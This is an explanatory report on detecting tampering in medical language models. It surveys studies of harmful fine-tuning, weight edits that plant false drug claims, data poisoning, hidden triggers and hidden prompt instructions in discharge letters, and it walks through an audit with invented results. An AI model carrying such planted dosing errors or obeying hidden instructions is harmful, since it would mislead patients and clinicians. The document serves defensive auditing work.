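Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect tampering. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on deliberately harmful medical answers. GPT-4o then recommended dangerous drug combinations for 60.2 per cent of patient notes, compared with 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on clean answers. But the version trained on harmful drug advice scored 80.2 per cent on MedQA, close to the clean version's 80.8 per cent.

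Changing the weights directly can have a similar result. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false biomedical claims into a model by altering a small share of its weights. The claims persisted when prompts were reworded, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

Neither study demonstrated a reliable internal test for the tampering, though Yang, Jin and colleagues found a possible sign of it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weights added by fine-tuning tended to be larger when more of the training answers were harmful. However, they compared models trained on 0, 50 and 100 per cent harmful answers, and a few false doses might leave no visible difference. An auditor with one downloaded model may have no clean version to compare it with. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning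 attacks* (2025) proposes an external check that compares a model's answers with established relationships in a medical database.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones in two general models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using the models' final-layer activations and output probabilities. Facts edited with ROME stood out partly because the models gave them unusually high probabilities. Two other editing methods left subtler traces, and the study did not cover fine-tuning. High confidence in an amlodipine dose would not be suspicious by itself, since a model may be very confident about a common dose it learned normally.

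*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's Astra could find a poisoned model among small language models by reading their weights as text, without running any code. Astra flagged a model poisoned throughout training in all 10 runs, but one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. The frontier models tested could often tell which model was suspicious but not what it did. An auditor with such a result would know that a medical model needed further tests but not which drugs to test.

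Two other methods look for different kinds of tampering. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used activations to detect whether someone had altered a model's safety training, and classified about 10 of 14 models correctly (71 per cent). *SCOUT* (2025) looks for hidden triggers, including ones that use ordinary healthcare terms, by measuring how strongly each word in the input pushes a model towards a particular output. It would probably miss a model that gave everyone the same wrong dose, because that model would have no trigger.

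The most direct medical test of an internal method tampers with the prompt instead of the weights. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in hospital discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma-3-27B. They read its activations with a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes activations in words and the other reconstructs the activations from the description. A judging model that could not see the letter then checked either the description or the answer for signs of the instructions.

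When the hidden instruction made the model leave out illnesses, the descriptions revealed it in up to 49 of 50 cases and the answers in 2 of 50. Detection was much worse when the hidden instruction was to recommend nifedipine, a relative of amlodipine. In the least visible version, the model recommended nifedipine all 50 times, but the descriptions revealed the instruction only 7 times and the answers never did. In Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged 6 of 50 descriptions for this version, the same number as for clean letters.

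These results may not carry over to models with altered weights. A hidden instruction is present in the prompt, so the activations may contain traces of it. A model with a false dose in its weights may represent that dose the same way it represents a correct one. Hauke and colleagues also cite a concern that such descriptions may reflect the describing model's stored knowledge rather than the content of the activations.

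For an open model, the auditor can do a much simpler check by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. If they match, the auditor almost certainly has the weights the developer released. A match doesn't rule out poisoned training data, so the auditor still has to compare the doses the model gives with current labels, drug by drug. Even that could miss a wrong dose that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

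### Corrections and deletions

Internal tests are more useful here because they may reveal that a model still stores the old fact after an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used ROME and MEMIT to edit general facts in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained a mask, a fixed pattern that sets some of an edited layer's weights to zero, to restore the original answers.

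On edits not used to train it, the mask made the models prefer the original answer to the new one in 68 to 82 per cent of cases. It removed between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the layer's weights. The mask could not have stored the original answers to facts outside its training data, so those answers must have survived the edits somewhere in the model. The researchers conclude that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers and suppresses the old answer.

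Suppose an engineer has used ROME to change the maximum dose of amlodipine that a model gives from 10 to 7.5 mg. An auditor could train a mask on other edits made in the same layer and apply it to a copy of the edited model. If the copy then gave 10 mg, the edit had suppressed the old dose without erasing it. Suppression may be acceptable for a correction if the model still gives users 7.5 mg, but the auditor should repeat the ordinary tests after any further training. It would not be acceptable if the aim were to delete a patient's private details.

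If 10 mg did not return, this would be only weak evidence that the edit had erased it, because the mask failed on roughly a fifth to a third of unseen edits. Those edits also covered the same ten kinds of fact as the training edits, and drug doses were not among them.

### A worked audit of one model

Suppose an auditor wants to examine how OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model with open weights, represents the starting dose of amlodipine. The results in this example are invented.

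The auditor first writes down the claim to test, which is that the model gives an amlodipine dose of 5 mg once daily for an adult with high blood pressure and no reason for a lower dose. The auditor then writes ten wordings of the question, each in two versions, one with "amlodipine" and one with "Norvasc". Five wordings are for finding neurons, and the other five are for testing them. The auditor also decides in advance which results would count against the claim.

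The model then answers all 20 prompts in free text, five times each. It gives the right dose in 48 of 50 answers about amlodipine and 41 of 50 about Norvasc. If most of the answers had been wrong, the auditor could have stopped here and reported that the model does not reliably give the dose.

To locate the dose, the auditor supplies the opening "The usual starting dose is" and runs knowledge attribution on the token "5". After removing neurons that also score highly for many other drugs, the auditor keeps the top 15. As a second method, the auditor patches activations between questions about amlodipine and lisinopril, one feed-forward block at a time. Nine of the 15 neurons lie in the eight layers with the largest patching effects. In a model with 32 layers, about four would lie there by chance.

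The auditor now replaces the 15 neurons' activations with their average values and measures the logit difference between the right dose and a wrong one. The test uses the five wordings set aside earlier, adapted for each control question. For comparison, the auditor repeats the test with 200 random sets of 15 neurons from the same layers.

| Question | Doses compared | Change with the 15 neurons | Middle 95% of random sets |
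|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, starting dose | 5 mg against 10 mg | −1.8 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Felodipine, starting dose | 5 mg against 10 mg | −1.5 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Lisinopril, starting dose | 10 mg against 5 mg | +0.2 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Amlodipine, maximum dose | 10 mg against 5 mg | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.3 |

The neurons clearly affect amlodipine's starting dose, but they affect felodipine's almost as much, so they are not specific to amlodipine. Disabling them did not make 10 mg noticeably more likely for lisinopril or for amlodipine's maximum dose, as it would have if they only promoted "5" in general. They may respond to starting doses of drugs in this class, or to names ending in "-dipine".

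In free text, disabling the neurons reduces right answers from 89 to 71 out of 100, while disabling a typical random set leaves 88. Most answers are still right, so other parts of the model must also be able to supply the dose.

Finally, the auditor adds cirrhosis to the patient's description. The unaltered model mentions the 2.5 mg option in only 12 of 50 answers, and the model with the neurons disabled mentions it in 11. The neurons therefore seem to play no part in adjusting the dose for liver disease. The model's usual omission of the lower dose matters more for patients, and the auditor could have discovered it without examining the model's internals.

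### What the auditor may write

The report should include the failures: the nine wrong answers about Norvasc, the effect on felodipine, the 71 right answers that survived, and the missing advice about cirrhosis. On these results, it could state:

Disabling 15 of OpenBioLLM-8B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons weakened its preference for 5 mg as the starting dose of amlodipine and had nearly the same effect for felodipine.

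It could not state:

> OpenBioLLM-8B stores the starting dose of amlodipine in 15 neurons, so its advice about this drug is reliable.

The second sentence bases a claim about storage on an effect on the answer, and it omits felodipine. Its conclusion about safety does not follow from the effect or from the storage claim.

Another auditor should be able to repeat the experiment from the report, which needs at least these details:

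| Item | Entry for this audit |
|---|---|
| The fact | Usual adult starting dose for high blood pressure, 5 mg once daily, with the date of the label |
| The prompts | All ten wordings in full, both drug names, and which wordings the auditor used to find the neurons |
| The units | Single neurons in the feed-forward blocks |
| How many were selected | 15 of 458,752, with the selection rule |
| The intervention | Activations replaced with their averages, and at which tokens |
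| The controls | 200 random sets, two neighbouring drugs, and amlodipine's maximum dose |

The auditor should also give the details that *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) recommends for any report on a clinical language model. These include the model's exact version, generation settings, the evaluators' qualifications, known failures and results for patient subgroups.

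### Access to the weights

An outside auditor can run this procedure only on a model with open weights. Patil and colleagues point out that companies with closed models often don't disclose the weights, the make-up of the training data or even an exact version number. *Has this Fact been Edited?* notes that an auditor could in theory estimate a closed model's output probabilities by sampling many answers, but sampling doesn't reveal activations or let the auditor change them.

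Developers of closed models can run the same tests internally. According to Hauke and colleagues, natural-language autoencoders have helped to audit a frontier model before its release. An outside auditor could choose the wordings and controls and ask the developer to run the tests, but would then have to trust the developer's results. Testing an open model instead would not solve this problem, because its neurons are not evidence of how a closed model produces a dose.

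It is unclear whether any medical regulator asked for evidence from inside a model in 2026. Patil and colleagues describe regulation as increasingly based on risk and on monitoring throughout a system's use. Their list of minimum reporting items does not include evidence from inside a model.
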